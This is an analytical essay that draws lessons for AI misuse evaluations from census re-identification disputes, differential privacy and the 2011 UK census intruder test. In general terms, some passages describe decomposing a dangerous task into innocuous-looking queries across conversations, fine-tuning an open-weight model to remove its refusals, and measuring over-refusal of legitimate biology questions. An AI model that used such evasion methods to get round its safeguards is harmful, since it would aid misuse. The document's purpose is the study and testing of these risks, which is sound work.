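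Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the Bureau needed a baseline, and the later study by Abowd and colleagues includes one. But Ruggles and Van Riper's simulation overstated how many matches chance would produce, because one real 40-year-old woman could match any number of simulated 40-year-old women. Abowd and colleagues let each real record match only once. Ruggles and Van Riper's comparison also relied on exact ages, which block tables don't give for most adults. In the later study, the reconstruction agreed with the census on exact age for 46.6% of people and on age band for 91.9%.

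Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, went further by using real census data. Francis guessed that each person belonged to the most common racial and ethnic group in their block, which required only their address. These guesses had an average precision of 75% for 98% of respondents, while the Bureau's attack had the same precision for 85% of them and also needed their age and sex. Francis's guesses also worked on a version of the 2010 data to which the Bureau had applied its new protection for 2020. Francis argued that either the new protection had failed, or an inference of this kind was never a breach and the Bureau had been counting the wrong thing.

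Francis's argument is sound for the overall figures, and the Bureau says that it means to allow inferences about groups, but the argument doesn't cover people who differ from the majority. Francis accepted that a threat might exist and suggested that the Bureau identify cases in which re-identification revealed substantially more than the statistics were supposed to, which the later study did. That study also applied the 2020 protection, a form of differential privacy, to the 2010 data, which reduced precision in the most exposed group to about 22%, close to that of guessing in proportion. Swapping half of all households reduced it only to 78%.

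Muralidhar and Ruggles object instead that the reconstruction is little more than looking things up in tables. That is true for most of the people counted, but as Abowd and colleagues reply, a simple attack is more worrying because more people can carry it out. The objection is also hard to reconcile with Ruggles and Van Riper's claim that no outsider would invest the "enormous time and resources" needed.

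Their stronger objection is that many of the matches are arbitrary. By their count, just 17.4% of people were the only one of their sex and age group in their block. In the Manhattan block, an attacker who knows that a woman is 23 could match her to any of the 50 records. With the invented breakdown above, pairing the women with records at random would give the right race and ethnicity 34.6% of the time, while guessing that every woman is non-Hispanic White would be right 52% of the time. An attacker could therefore reconstruct all 50 records perfectly without learning which one belongs to whom. This objection undermines the national totals, but not the results for the most exposed group, which contains only people who were unique.

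Muralidhar and Ruggles also consider the Bureau's confirmation of its matches circular. In the census-quality test, the attacker's file and the answers used to check the attack both came from the confidential census. The test therefore measures how often the attack succeeds, but doesn't show that an outsider could tell which inferences were right. In *Response to Hullman's Blog Post*, Ruggles quotes Ron Jarmin, then the Bureau's acting director, as stating that more than half of the matches were wrong and that an outside attacker had no way to confirm them.

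Abowd and colleagues answer that an attacker could check a sample of people by fieldwork or a small survey. Ruggles thinks an attacker who did this would find mostly errors and give up. That is plausible for an attacker who uses commercial data on everyone, but less so for one who targets people who seem to be unique and unlike their neighbours. But this attacker has to pick them from the reconstructed file, where some people who look unusual belong to households swapped in from elsewhere. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025), a study of privacy methods for the census, also objects that a real attacker couldn't identify who was vulnerable. Abowd and colleagues chose the exposed group using people's true answers, so an outsider working from the reconstruction might not achieve 95%.

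The critics are also right that nobody has documented a real attack of this kind. *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a report by an independent National Academies panel, found no known case in which anyone outside the Bureau had re-identified people from the swapped tables. As with the attacks on health data, the lack of known cases is weak evidence about attackers who want to stay hidden, and Jarmin and colleagues add that the Bureau generally doesn't confirm suspected breaches in public. They quote a state demographer who said that people could build individual records from earlier census tables, though it was "a pain in the neck". So at least one data user knew of the method, but that is not evidence that anyone used it to identify people.

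The last major objection concerns harm. Ruggles and Van Riper say that the census records only basic facts, many of which are available from sources such as voter registers. Abowd and colleagues point out that other census tables could expose a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or a household that breaks the occupancy limit in its lease, but they didn't reconstruct those details themselves. *Generate-then-Verify* (2025) offers some evidence on household data. The Bureau's approach, applied to household tables, didn't reconstruct any block uniquely. A method that looked for individual households recovered many of them with certainty, and in about 40% of the blocks tested, at least one household was unique on eight of its ten recorded characteristics. Household details are therefore harder to reconstruct than race and age, but some can still be recovered.

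After these exchanges, the critics' case against the national match rates still stands, as does their point that the attack has no known real-world victim. The Bureau's case that its tables exposed a minority of people also stands, at least against an attacker with good outside data. Ruggles concedes that very small blocks may pose a risk now that the Bureau no longer swaps records, and suggests merging them with larger ones. The National Academies panel supported the aim of stronger protection, but found that the Bureau's new system had delayed the results, damaged the quality of some data and contributed to cutting the number of block-level tables in the main file from 73 to 36. Evidence of a weakness in the old system doesn't by itself show that a particular replacement was worth its drawbacks.

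### Testing combinations of outputs

Jarmin and colleagues say that agencies used to review each data product separately and then forget about it. They want methods that support composition, which lets an agency calculate a limit on the combined risk of several releases from its analysis of each one. Without such a method, an agency has to test every new product together with all the earlier ones.

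AI developers face a similar problem if they judge a model's answers one at a time. A user could divide a dangerous task into questions that each look harmless and spread them over several conversations or accounts. Evaluators should therefore give testers a harmless proxy task, let them collect answers that each pass the developer's safety checks, and score what they can put together from those answers. Evaluators should also question any rule that treats one form of output, such as general explanations, as safe if a user or another model could convert it into a form the developer withholds, such as instructions.

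The census result doesn't predict what such a test would find, because a published count always narrows down the possible records, while a model's answers can be wrong or contradict one another. A hundred partial answers might add up to a complete plan or to a muddle that only an expert could sort out.

### Varying the adversary's resources

Testing the release against only one of the Bureau's two attackers would have been misleading. Results from the commercial file alone would have understated the risk from someone with better data, and an attacker with the census-quality file may not have existed in 2010. Comparing the two shows how much the risk depends on outside data and roughly what to expect as that data improves. An AI evaluation could likewise repeat a task with adversaries who differ in one respect, such as access to better software tools or a second model.

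Assuming the strongest adversary isn't always the cautious choice. Jarmin and colleagues imagine an agency that considers only an attacker like Amazon, which already knows the addresses and purchases of much of the population. The agency might conclude that publishing those facts would do no harm, although a nosy neighbour would learn a lot from them. AI evaluators would make the same mistake if they considered only a state laboratory as the adversary.

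Evaluators could also copy the Bureau's use of the true records as an upper limit. On a harmless laboratory task, they could give some participants correct instructions written by an expert. If those participants mostly failed too, they would mainly be lacking something other than information, such as practical skill. A low success rate with the model would then be weak evidence that its advice was poor, and the result could change quickly if participants had more practice or better equipment.

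### Fixing the baseline in advance

In 2018, the Bureau decided to replace its old protections based on the reconstruction alone. It analyzed how much the attack improved on guessing only later, after critics had asked for this. The Bureau also changed its measurements. Hullman (2021), in *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census' motivation for using differential privacy*, gives the Bureau's earlier worst-case figure as roughly 180 million confirmed re-identifications. The figure was 208.5 million in the full study, which used a different rule for comparing ages. Ruggles (2024), in *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong*, complains of an "evolving rationale".

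These changes don't make the later results wrong. The exposed group follows from the counterfactual definition of a breach, so the Bureau didn't need to search the data to find it. But Jarmin and colleagues themselves say that an agency should measure risk by criteria set in advance. By that standard, the Bureau should have set the definition and the baseline before the attack. It could then have avoided much of the argument about whether 46% was high.

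An AI developer has a stronger incentive to choose a convenient baseline, because the result may determine whether it can release a product. Before testing, it should write down what the adversary can do without the model, what will count as success, and how large an improvement would require stronger safeguards. If it later finds a better measure, it can report both.

### Finding the people whom a model helps most

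An average effect is the sum of each group's effect multiplied by that group's share of the total:

average uplift = Σ (share of group *g* × uplift in group *g*)

Suppose that 5% of the participants in a study have practical training, and that a model raises their success rate from 20% to 70% but doesn't change anyone else's. The average success rate rises by only 2.5 percentage points.

The census example can help evaluators find such a group. The exposed people were those for whom guessing failed but matching worked. In an AI evaluation, the closest equivalent would be people who lack only what the model supplies. For a biological task, they might be skilled technicians who don't know how to design the work. For a cyberattack, they might be criminals who have access to a network but can't write the software they need.

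Evaluators need to name such groups beforehand and recruit enough of their members. Abowd and colleagues had records on 276 million people, so chance hardly affected their results for any large group. In a trial with 200 participants, the 5% with training would be ten people, perhaps five with the model and five without, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Looking through many groups afterwards can produce false alarms. If a model helped nobody and evaluators ran 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one group that it seemed to help.

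For each group, evaluators should also separate how many people get usable help from how often that help leads to success. Swapping kept 28% of the most exposed people out of the attacker's reach but barely protected the rest. A filter on an AI model could similarly stop some users completely and leave the others with answers as good as before. If 72% of users get past the filter and 95% of those succeed, the overall success rate is 68%. A model that answered everyone but gave worse advice could have the same rate. The developer would need to fix the filter in the first case and reduce the model's ability in the second.

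## Deciding how pessimistic to be

A statistical agency can never be sure it has thought of every attacker. Some computer scientists conclude that it should publish data only in ways that limit the damage no matter what an attacker knows. A group of statisticians and data managers object that this guards against attacks nobody makes and leaves researchers with poor data. AI developers face a similar choice between testing a model against the strongest misuser they can imagine and testing it against the people they expect to use it.

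### Protection against any outside information

Differential privacy, which the Census Bureau adopted for 2020, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let *M* be a method that adds random noise before publication. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

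Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

No result can be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's real data as with different data. Protection weakens as ε grows, but at ε = 0 a person's data make no difference, so the output is useless.

For example, each respondent to a survey on a sensitive yes-or-no question might secretly give the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. An attacker who thought there was a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a neighbour's true answer was yes can raise that estimate only to 25% (odds of 3 to 9) after seeing the neighbour's "yes". The agency can still estimate the share of all respondents whose true answer is yes. If 30% say yes, the estimate is 2 × (0.30 − 0.25), or 10%.

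The same limit applies to any differentially private release:

odds after publication ≤ e^ε × odds before publication

An attacker's outside information affects the odds they start with but not how far the release shifts those odds, so the agency doesn't have to list what attackers know.

Narayanan and Felten (2014) argue in *No silver bullet* that no such list can be trusted. They complain that defenders of ordinary anonymisation consider only attackers who use free public data and want to identify nearly everyone. This leaves out a spouse, nosy neighbour or political rival who cares about one person, and an opportunist who will take whatever matches turn up. An attack that works on only 1% of Americans would still affect more than three million people. Outside information also tends to become more detailed every year, and an agency can't fix a file that people have already downloaded. New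 York City released records of about 173 million taxi trips with the identities of drivers and cabs disguised, and when someone worked out the identities, the city could not withdraw the records.

Their best evidence comes from the Heritage Health Prize, a $3 million competition to predict patients' health from insurance claims. Khaled El Emam's team prepared the data and estimated that the chance of re-identifying a person was 0.84%. The organisers asked Narayanan to attack the file before release. He assumed, among other things, that the attacker knew the year of each medical visit, and found that up to 12.5% of patients might be identifiable. The estimates differ by a factor of about 15 because El Emam's team and Narayanan assumed different attackers.

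El Emam and Arbuckle, in *De-Identification*, reply that the higher figure needs an attacker who knows seven of a patient's diagnosis codes, which many patients don't know themselves. They add that Narayanan's attack identified nobody, and that their own attempt to match the file with a Californian hospital database had a very low success rate. These are good reasons to doubt that 12.5% is the risk from a likely intruder, but they don't show that 0.84% is the true risk, since that figure also depends on an assumed attacker. Narayanan thought that no large database suitable for matching was publicly available at the time, but one could become available after the release.

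### Planning for likely intruders

Hafner, Lenz, Ritchie and Welpton (2015) argue the opposite in *Evidence-based, context-sensitive, user-centred, risk-managed SDC planning*. They accept that worst cases help methodologists compare techniques on equal terms, but think they are a bad guide to what an agency should release. Felix Ritchie and Richard Welpton had long experience of managing researchers' access to confidential data.

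In their experience, breaches come overwhelmingly from mistakes and from users who avoid tedious procedures. They therefore recommend an "idiot" model of the user, with malicious intruders as an extreme subset. They looked for cases of researchers re-identifying people for gain and found two anecdotes but no verified case. They argue that focusing on clever attackers leads agencies to neglect the breaches that do happen.

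They also object to the word "risk", because nobody has the data to calculate how likely it is that an intruder with enough motive, skill and outside information exists. Following the economist Frank Knight, they call this uncertainty, meaning something that can't be measured as a probability. A formula may hide this uncertainty by giving a precise answer about an invented attacker.

In *User-centred threat identification for anonymised microdata*, Hafner, Lenz and Ritchie add that the usual worst cases are only the worst ones that statisticians can handle mathematically. It would be worse if somebody put the original records online, because then no amount of blurring in the published file would help.

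Hafner and colleagues' case study shows how excessive caution can make data less useful. In earlier files from a European survey of business innovation, every value of every continuous variable had been altered, and users considered the files fit only for teaching. By thinking about how accredited researchers would use the data, Hafner and colleagues were able to produce a file with under 1% of the values of a single variable altered. Contracts and checks on users provided much of the protection, so the result doesn't show that the agency could have put the same file on a public website. Hafner and colleagues concede that for a public file, one malicious person anywhere might be enough to breach confidentiality.

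According to *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013), Leon Willenborg, a Dutch specialist in disclosure control, thought the field had become too abstract and that agencies would avoid overprotecting data if they understood how intruders work. Real intruders are hard to study, so he suggested that agencies use "friendly intruders", employees who would try to uncover information and record what knowledge and effort it took.

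### What each mistake costs

Lacking such evidence caused problems for Britain's Department of Health. It used to publish even very small counts of late abortions by medical condition, but in the 2003 figures it withheld counts below ten, following ONS guidance. In 2005 the ProLife Alliance, a campaign group, requested the full figures under freedom of information law. The department refused because it feared someone might identify the women.

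In *Department of Health v Information Commissioner*, a tribunal ruled in 2009 that the department held the abortion figures as personal data but could disclose them without breaching data protection principles. The department appealed and lost in the High Court in 2011. The Christian Institute, a campaign group, reported in *Court demands release of abortion numbers* that the judge agreed the risk of identification was "extremely remote". Tudor and colleagues write that the court found the department's rules overly cautious in some circumstances and did not regard the figures as personal data. They think the department lost largely because it could offer no practical evidence that anyone might be identified. The case led the ICO to recommend the motivated intruder test.

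The department had some basis for its fear. Hafner and colleagues report that people had used UK abortion statistics to identify a doctor who performed late abortions, though not any of the patients. But a threshold of ten applies to every table, regardless of what an outsider could learn from it. The department spent six years defending that threshold without showing how an attack on these figures would work.

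If releasing something brings a benefit *B* and a breach would do harm *H*, release is worthwhile when the probability of a breach is below *B*/*H*. Experience can sometimes show whether the probability is that low. One research facility recorded three deliberate breaches of procedure and about ten mistakes in some 6,000 visits, none of them an attempt to identify anyone. If visits are independent and staff would have noticed an attempt, this record would be unlikely if the rate were above one attempt in 2,000 visits. That may be low enough for a supervised room of social scientists, but one in 2,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users would be 50,000 people.

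If the harm were a million times the benefit, a developer would need to know that its probability was below one in a million, which would take about three million independent trials without a failure. The evidence-based approach therefore works best for frequent, limited harms. For rare catastrophes, developers need another way to rule out dangers, and the obvious candidate is testing with unusually strong adversaries.

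### The census parameter

An agency that uses differential privacy doesn't have to choose an attacker, but somebody still has to choose ε. Muralidhar and Ruggles's *Escalation of Commitment* traces how the Census Bureau made that choice. The Bureau first used 4.2 to produce a trial version of its 2010 data. Users complained that it was too inaccurate, and the Bureau raised the value to 10.61, then 19.61, and finally 39.91 for the data on individuals. Even so, critics found blocks with children but no adults in the published 2020 tables.

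The table gives e^ε for each value of ε, and for two smaller values of the kind the inventors of differential privacy had in mind. The last column applies the limit on odds to an attacker who starts out 1% sure of some fact about a person.

| ε | e^ε | Highest certainty the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1.1 | 3 | 2.9% |
| 4.2 | 67 | 40% |
| 10.61 | About 40,500 | 99.8% |
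| 19.61 | About 330 million | Over 99.999% |
| 39.91 | About 2 × 10¹⁷ | Almost 100% |

By the second trial version, the guarantee already allowed an attacker to become nearly certain about a fact of this kind. At 39.91, it rules out almost nothing that would worry an ordinary person. The Bureau's method also uses a relaxed definition, which adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, said of another system that "anything much bigger than one is not a very reassuring guarantee".

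Muralidhar and Ruggles treat e^ε as the odds of disclosure, which would make disclosure almost certain. This misreads the inequality, which limits what an attacker could learn rather than predicting what one will learn. Reaching that limit might take an attacker who already knows everyone else's answers and extracts all the information in the release. When the Census Bureau applied its 2020 noise to the 2010 data, its simulated attack was right about only 22% of the matched people in the most exposed group. This is evidence that the noise defeats one good attack, but a better attack might still succeed.

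With total privacy loss set at 39.91, the Bureau's defence rests mostly on the kind of evidence that differential privacy was supposed to make unnecessary. The method still lets the Bureau describe precisely the noise it added and total the privacy loss over many tables. But the Bureau set that total by weighing privacy against users' complaints, the sort of judgement Hafner and colleagues say agencies should admit to making.

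### A worst case for an open-weight model

AI developers have no equivalent of differential privacy's ε, because nobody knows how to prove that a model can't raise anyone's chance of causing harm by more than a given factor. A developer that wants to plan for the worst case therefore has to build an adversary and test what it can do with the model.

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The assumed adversary knew machine learning well, had the infrastructure for large training runs, could collect specialised data, and had a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars. But it could not have built a comparable model from scratch. That limit makes sense, because anyone who could build one would gain little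 from the release.

They first trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, which they managed without damaging its general ability. They then trained separate versions to excel at biology and at breaking into computer systems, and compared them with these baselines:

- **OpenAI's o3**, a hosted model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. For the biology tests they used a version without refusals, to represent someone who had got round the safeguards.
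- **Other open-weight models**, namely DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, for biology only.
- **Human experts**, where they had scores.

For biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On outside tests it scored about as well as o3, and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with web access. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. On exercises that imitate whole computer networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

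OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

The study sets a good example by stating its assumption about the attacker, so readers can see whom OpenAI had in mind and argue about it. But it tests only the worst case that OpenAI chose to build. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data were limited and their software tools simple, and that an attacker might do better by combining several models. They also did not give the rival open-weight models the same harmful training, which would tend to exaggerate what gpt-oss added.

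They acknowledge that comparison with rivals can also make every release look acceptable while the total danger keeps growing, if each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last. The comparison goes out of date quickly too. In April 2026 SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its biological content filter switched off, and the model beat every expert's score on the fixed question sets.

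### Testing a hosted model with its safeguards on

GPT-5.5's scores measure what the model can do, but ordinary users of a hosted service also have to get past the filter, so a test with the safeguards on is closer to their situation.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices several commercial models with their safeguards in place. The novices' accuracy on difficult biology questions was over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices who had only the internet. Of the participants with models, 89.6% gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. The safeguards therefore gave little protection on these tasks, but participants didn't necessarily defeat them, since many questions may never have triggered a refusal.

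Safeguards also vary greatly between models. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the least cautious of 52 models refused fewer than 10% of dangerous queries and the most cautious refused almost all of them. SecureBio also counted refusals of legitimate questions, because a model that refused every question from biologists would get a perfect score on the dangerous ones. A developer that looked only at dangerous queries would repeat the health department's mistake.

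The two designs support different conclusions:

| Test | If the adversary fails | If the adversary succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adversary, safeguards removed | Weaker adversaries would probably fail too | The model has the ability, but novices may be unable to use it |
| Novices, hosted model with safeguards on | Similar novices would probably fail on that service | More capable users could probably succeed as well |

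A developer can reasonably rely on a hosted model's safeguards as long as they work and the weights stay secret. Because developers can't rely on safeguards once the weights are open, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls testing with hostile further training a necessary step before an open-weight release.

### Reasoning from strong adversaries to weak ones

Disclosure control has long used the argument in the table's first row, that if a statistical expert can't break a file's protection, neither can a passenger who finds the disc on a train. The argument is valid when the strong adversary has everything the weak one has and uses it at least as well. Then *p*(weak) ≤ *p*(strong), where *p* is the chance of success, so any upper limit on *p*(strong) also applies to *p*(weak). For example, if 50 failures in 50 independent attempts rule out success rates above about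 6% for a strong team, they also rule them out for weaker adversaries.

A strong team's success does not establish a minimum for what weaker adversaries can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cited, which was run with the models' safety classifiers off. Only four of 77 novices with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of 76 who had just the internet, even though such models had outscored experts on written tests. A developer that treated an expert's success as proof of danger from novices would withhold models unnecessarily, though that success is still a reason for concern about experts.

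The reasoning fails if the test adversary is strong in the wrong skill. Suppose a task requires someone to adapt a model and then judge whether its biological advice is sound. A team of machine learning engineers has a 90% chance of completing the first step and a 5% chance of completing the second, so it succeeds 4.5% of the time. A biologist with modest computing skills has chances of 40% and 60%, and so succeeds 24% of the time. Testing only the engineers would badly understate what the biologist could do, even though the engineers look like the stronger adversary because they have more money and better equipment.

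OpenAI's adversary was strongest in machine learning but also had some biology expertise, because Wallace and colleagues used data prepared with specialists. They argue that a novice could not have assembled some of those data, so their results help to set an upper limit for novices. That seems fair for the written questions they tested. It is less convincing for a skilled laboratory worker, because the tests did not include such a person interpreting the altered model's answers or acting on them. A biologist's lack of machine-learning skill may also be becoming less of an obstacle. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that coding assistants are reducing the expertise needed to retrain biological models. If an assistant raised the imaginary biologist's chance of adapting the model from 40% to 80%, the overall chance would rise to 48%.

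Testing a model by itself can also miss what a person adds. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone usually beat novices who used them, by 49% to 25% on one molecular biology test. On a broad test of expert knowledge, however, the novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found some of the broad test's questions online, so this is weak evidence that people improved on the models. Even so, testers shouldn't assume that a model's own score is the highest a person could reach with its help.

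Persistence can also reverse the ranking of attackers. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of their professional hacking challenges. They thought a well-funded group might make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but that the number would deter someone trying to avoid detection on a live system. A less skilled attacker with months to spare and no fear of detection may therefore succeed where an expert limited to a dozen attempts fails.

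Anyone who takes a strong adversary's failure as evidence that weaker ones would fail too should compare the strong adversary with each weaker one on local knowledge, hands-on skill, number of attempts, any other resources, and what counts as success. If a weaker adversary has more of any resource or an easier goal, the developer needs a separate test for that adversary.

Some uncertainty will remain, and withholding a model also has drawbacks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a welfare model of open-weight release, recommends that reviewers name the groups a restriction would affect and list what each could use instead. If determined attackers already have a comparable model and small security teams don't, withholding a new one mainly hurts the security teams. If the attackers have no substitute, the delay may be very valuable, provided someone uses the time to put protections in place.

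## Testing the assumptions with recruited intruders: the 2011 UK census

An agency can check some of its assumptions about intruders by recruiting people to act as intruders. Students had already done this for Britain's Ministry of Justice with data on reoffending. They matched an offender named on a local news website to the data, and the ministry released a coarser version. ONS ran a larger test on tables from the 2011 census before publishing them. Tudor and colleagues, who describe the test, believed that no other statistical office had tried this with real census data.

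### Why most claims had to be wrong

ONS wanted to publish tables for areas with as few as 100 residents, and to include counts of one. Its main protection was swapping household records between areas, a method the US Census Bureau also used in 2010. ONS was more likely to swap distinctive households. It swapped only a small proportion overall, so many counts of one still described a real local person, but a reader couldn't tell which counts those were.

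ONS couldn't count a single correct identification as a failure, the way network security testers usually count a single break-in, because some readers were bound to recognise somebody in the tables. The government had promised only that no statistics would identify a person "with a high degree of confidence". The registrars general, who were responsible for the census, agreed to small counts as long as there was "sufficient uncertainty" about whether they were genuine. Nobody had defined how much uncertainty was sufficient. Tudor and colleagues took it to mean that, at a minimum, most claims to have identified someone should be wrong.

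This pass mark limits the share of claims that are correct, but not the number of people exposed. A release that led to 1,000 correct claims and 1,100 wrong ones would pass. That is defensible for a census but not for severe harms from AI, where a person who succeeds in building a weapon can do just as much harm however many others fail.

### The participants and their resources

Tudor and colleagues thought students might have been ideal intruders, but the tables were still unpublished, so everyone who saw them needed clearance to handle secret material. ONS therefore recruited 18 of its own staff and contractors, from administrative officers to directors. Only two had much experience of disclosure control. The others could read census tables and search the web well, which was how ONS interpreted the "reasonable competence" of the ICO's motivated intruder. Many said they were too busy, but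 others volunteered once the test was under way because they enjoyed looking up their own neighbourhoods.

Each participant chose an area and received 89 tables for it. ONS selected the tables it considered riskiest, those with the smallest areas or the most detail. Where several tables were similar, ONS made only one or two because it lacked the staff time to prepare them all.

Participants had a 20-minute briefing on the census's protections and then about three and a half hours to search. ONS judged that a real intruder might reasonably spend that long. Under its rules, ONS had to consider whether identifying someone would take a disproportionate amount of time, effort and expertise.

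ONS put the tables on one laptop and provided unrestricted internet access on another, so that nobody could email census data out of the building. Participants could spend up to £50 on websites that sell names, addresses and ages, an amount ONS chose after reviewing what those sites offered. They had no outside database to match against the tables in bulk. The law on official statistics covers identification using other published information, and ONS thought that a member of the public could usually search such sources only one person at a time.

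ONS suggested four approaches:

- Look for yourself or your household.
- Look for someone you know.
- Start with public information about a person and look for that person in the tables.
- Start with an unusual count in the tables and look for the person online.

Participants were free to try anything else. ONS also asked them to look for facts they didn't already know, because the registrars general worried more about attribute disclosure than about people merely recognising someone.

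### Checking claims against the census forms

For every claim, the participant wrote down a name, an address, the relevant cell of the table and a level of confidence. ONS staff then checked it in five steps:

1. They noted the table and the cell.
2. They found the record behind that cell in the database used to make the tables, which already included swapped households and estimates for missing answers.
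3. They noted the number of the census form that the record came from.
4. They opened the scanned image of that form.
5. They compared the name and address on the form with the participant's claim.

This procedure was a little harsh on the participants. Suppose a participant claimed that a count of one represented a neighbour, but ONS had swapped the neighbour with a person of the same age, sex and occupation. ONS would mark the claim wrong, even though the table described the neighbour accurately. Tudor and colleagues defended the rule by arguing that the two people would probably differ in other tables, so anything else the participant inferred would probably be false.

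### How often the intruders were right

The participants made more than 50 claims in total. Nobody made more than eight, and two people made none. ONS withheld the exact counts to protect confidentiality, but the published percentages imply that about 45% of all claims were correct, so the tables passed narrowly. If 25 of 55 claims were correct, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 32% to 59% even if the claims were independent. A larger test might therefore have found that most claims were correct.

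| Participant's confidence | Share of claims that were correct |
|---|---|
| 80–100% | 47% |
| 60–79% | 67% |
| 40–59% | 38% |
| 20–39% | 11% |
| 0–19% | 0% |

Tudor and colleagues expected people to press the claims they were most confident in, and a court to take those claims most seriously. They stress that most claims in the top confidence band were wrong. But two-thirds of the claims in the band below were right. If the two bands contained equal numbers of claims, 57% of the claims made with at least 60% confidence were correct, so the tables would fail if ONS applied its rule to those claims alone. Each band contains few claims, so the drop in accuracy in the top band may be due to chance.

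AI evaluators could also ask participants how confident they are in their answers, as the census test did. If participants in an uplift study are no surer of their correct answers than of their wrong ones, they can't tell a model's good advice from its bad advice, and an accuracy score alone wouldn't show this.

The intruders were right in 61% of claims about themselves or their families, compared with 36% of claims about neighbours. These figures imply that over a third of all claims concerned the participants or their families, who are unlikely targets for a real intruder. Tables for the smallest areas were the source of 94% of claims.

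Swapping and missing census forms explain only some of the wrong claims. Others arose because participants forgot what they had written on their own forms, guessed wrongly how a relative had described a job or an illness, or misread a table. A more careful intruder would avoid some of these mistakes, so ONS shouldn't count on them as protection. Several participants worried that small counts of ethnic or religious groups would expose somebody. In each case, the participant had misread the table or swapping had altered the count.

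Only one claim linked information from the internet to a person in the tables, and it was wrong. Other participants tried this but couldn't match what they found online to a small count. Participants learned something new about a person in very few cases, and not all of those inferences were correct.

ONS also used the test to find weak points in the tables. Over half of the claims came from a handful of tables, nearly all of which included both age and sex. The three most popular tables produced a higher share of correct claims than the others. ONS gave priority to reviewing such tables before publication.

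### How the design affected the result

ONS staff understood census tables better than most of the public, which probably made their claims more accurate. But they had no reason to want the census to fail, so they may not have worked as hard or for as long as a journalist with a story to write or a relative in a family dispute. It is hard to tell which effect was larger, but the test is better evidence of what curious colleagues could do than of what determined opponents could do.

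By choosing the riskiest tables, ONS gave participants a better chance of finding someone in half a day than 89 ordinary tables would have. But a real intruder could use every published table, and would have more opportunities in total. Having fewer opportunities would lower the number of correct claims, but it wouldn't necessarily make the test easier to pass, because the pass mark was a share of claims.

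Leaving out similar tables almost certainly made the census look safer. Suppose one table counts 12 children aged 0 to 4 in an area and another counts 13 aged 0 to 5. Subtraction shows that the area has one five-year-old. If both tables also cover health, subtraction may also reveal that child's health. Statisticians call this differencing. The participants had fewer chances to try it and could not combine tables on the scale that the US Census Bureau's researchers later did.

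Excluding whole databases also made the participants less likely to succeed. A company with a file on every household could have looked for matches across an entire city, while the participants searched for one person at a time and moved between two laptops. ONS had a legal reason for this limit, but it can infer little from the result about what such a company could do. This part of the test is probably also less realistic now, because an AI agent of the kind that Lermen and colleagues built can search for many people cheaply, although swapped households and out-of-date information would still hinder it.

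The test's most serious weakness is that it probably understated attribute disclosure, the risk that the registrars general cared about most. ONS had asked participants to look for new facts about the people they found, but many stopped once they thought they had found someone, and some may not have realised that they could learn more. Tudor and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few cases to draw broad conclusions. ONS could have reduced the problem by giving participants a second task, such as choosing one person they had found and listing everything the tables revealed about that person.

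An AI evaluator can make the same mistake by letting participants stop after the first useful answer. If the threat involves several steps, the evaluator has to ask participants to attempt all of them. Otherwise, the evaluator may conclude that participants couldn't complete the later steps when they just hadn't tried.

ONS had hoped to compare different swapping rates and to give some participants more than one area, but the work proved too demanding. Without those comparisons, the test can't show how much of the protection came from swapping and how much from ordinary errors. A small control group working with unswapped tables would have helped separate the two effects.

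### What eighteen failures would show

Even a perfect result from 18 people would have left a lot of uncertainty. If each tester has a probability *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance that all 18 fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁸. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 15%

So if nobody had succeeded, the true success rate could still have been as high as about one in seven. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 testers who all fail, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299.

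One of the main conclusions of Tudor and colleagues is that identifying anyone correctly without personal knowledge is "virtually impossible". Nobody in the test managed it, but even if all 18 participants tried, the upper limit on the success rate would be 15%. If only ten made a serious attempt, the limit rises to 26%. The test is good evidence that such identification was difficult for people with an afternoon and a web browser, but it can't show that success would be rare if thousands of people tried.

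The testers weren't fully independent either. They worked for the same organisation, heard the same briefing and received the same guide to finding people online, so they may all have missed the same method. If their 18 attempts were only as informative as six independent ones, the upper limit would be 39%.

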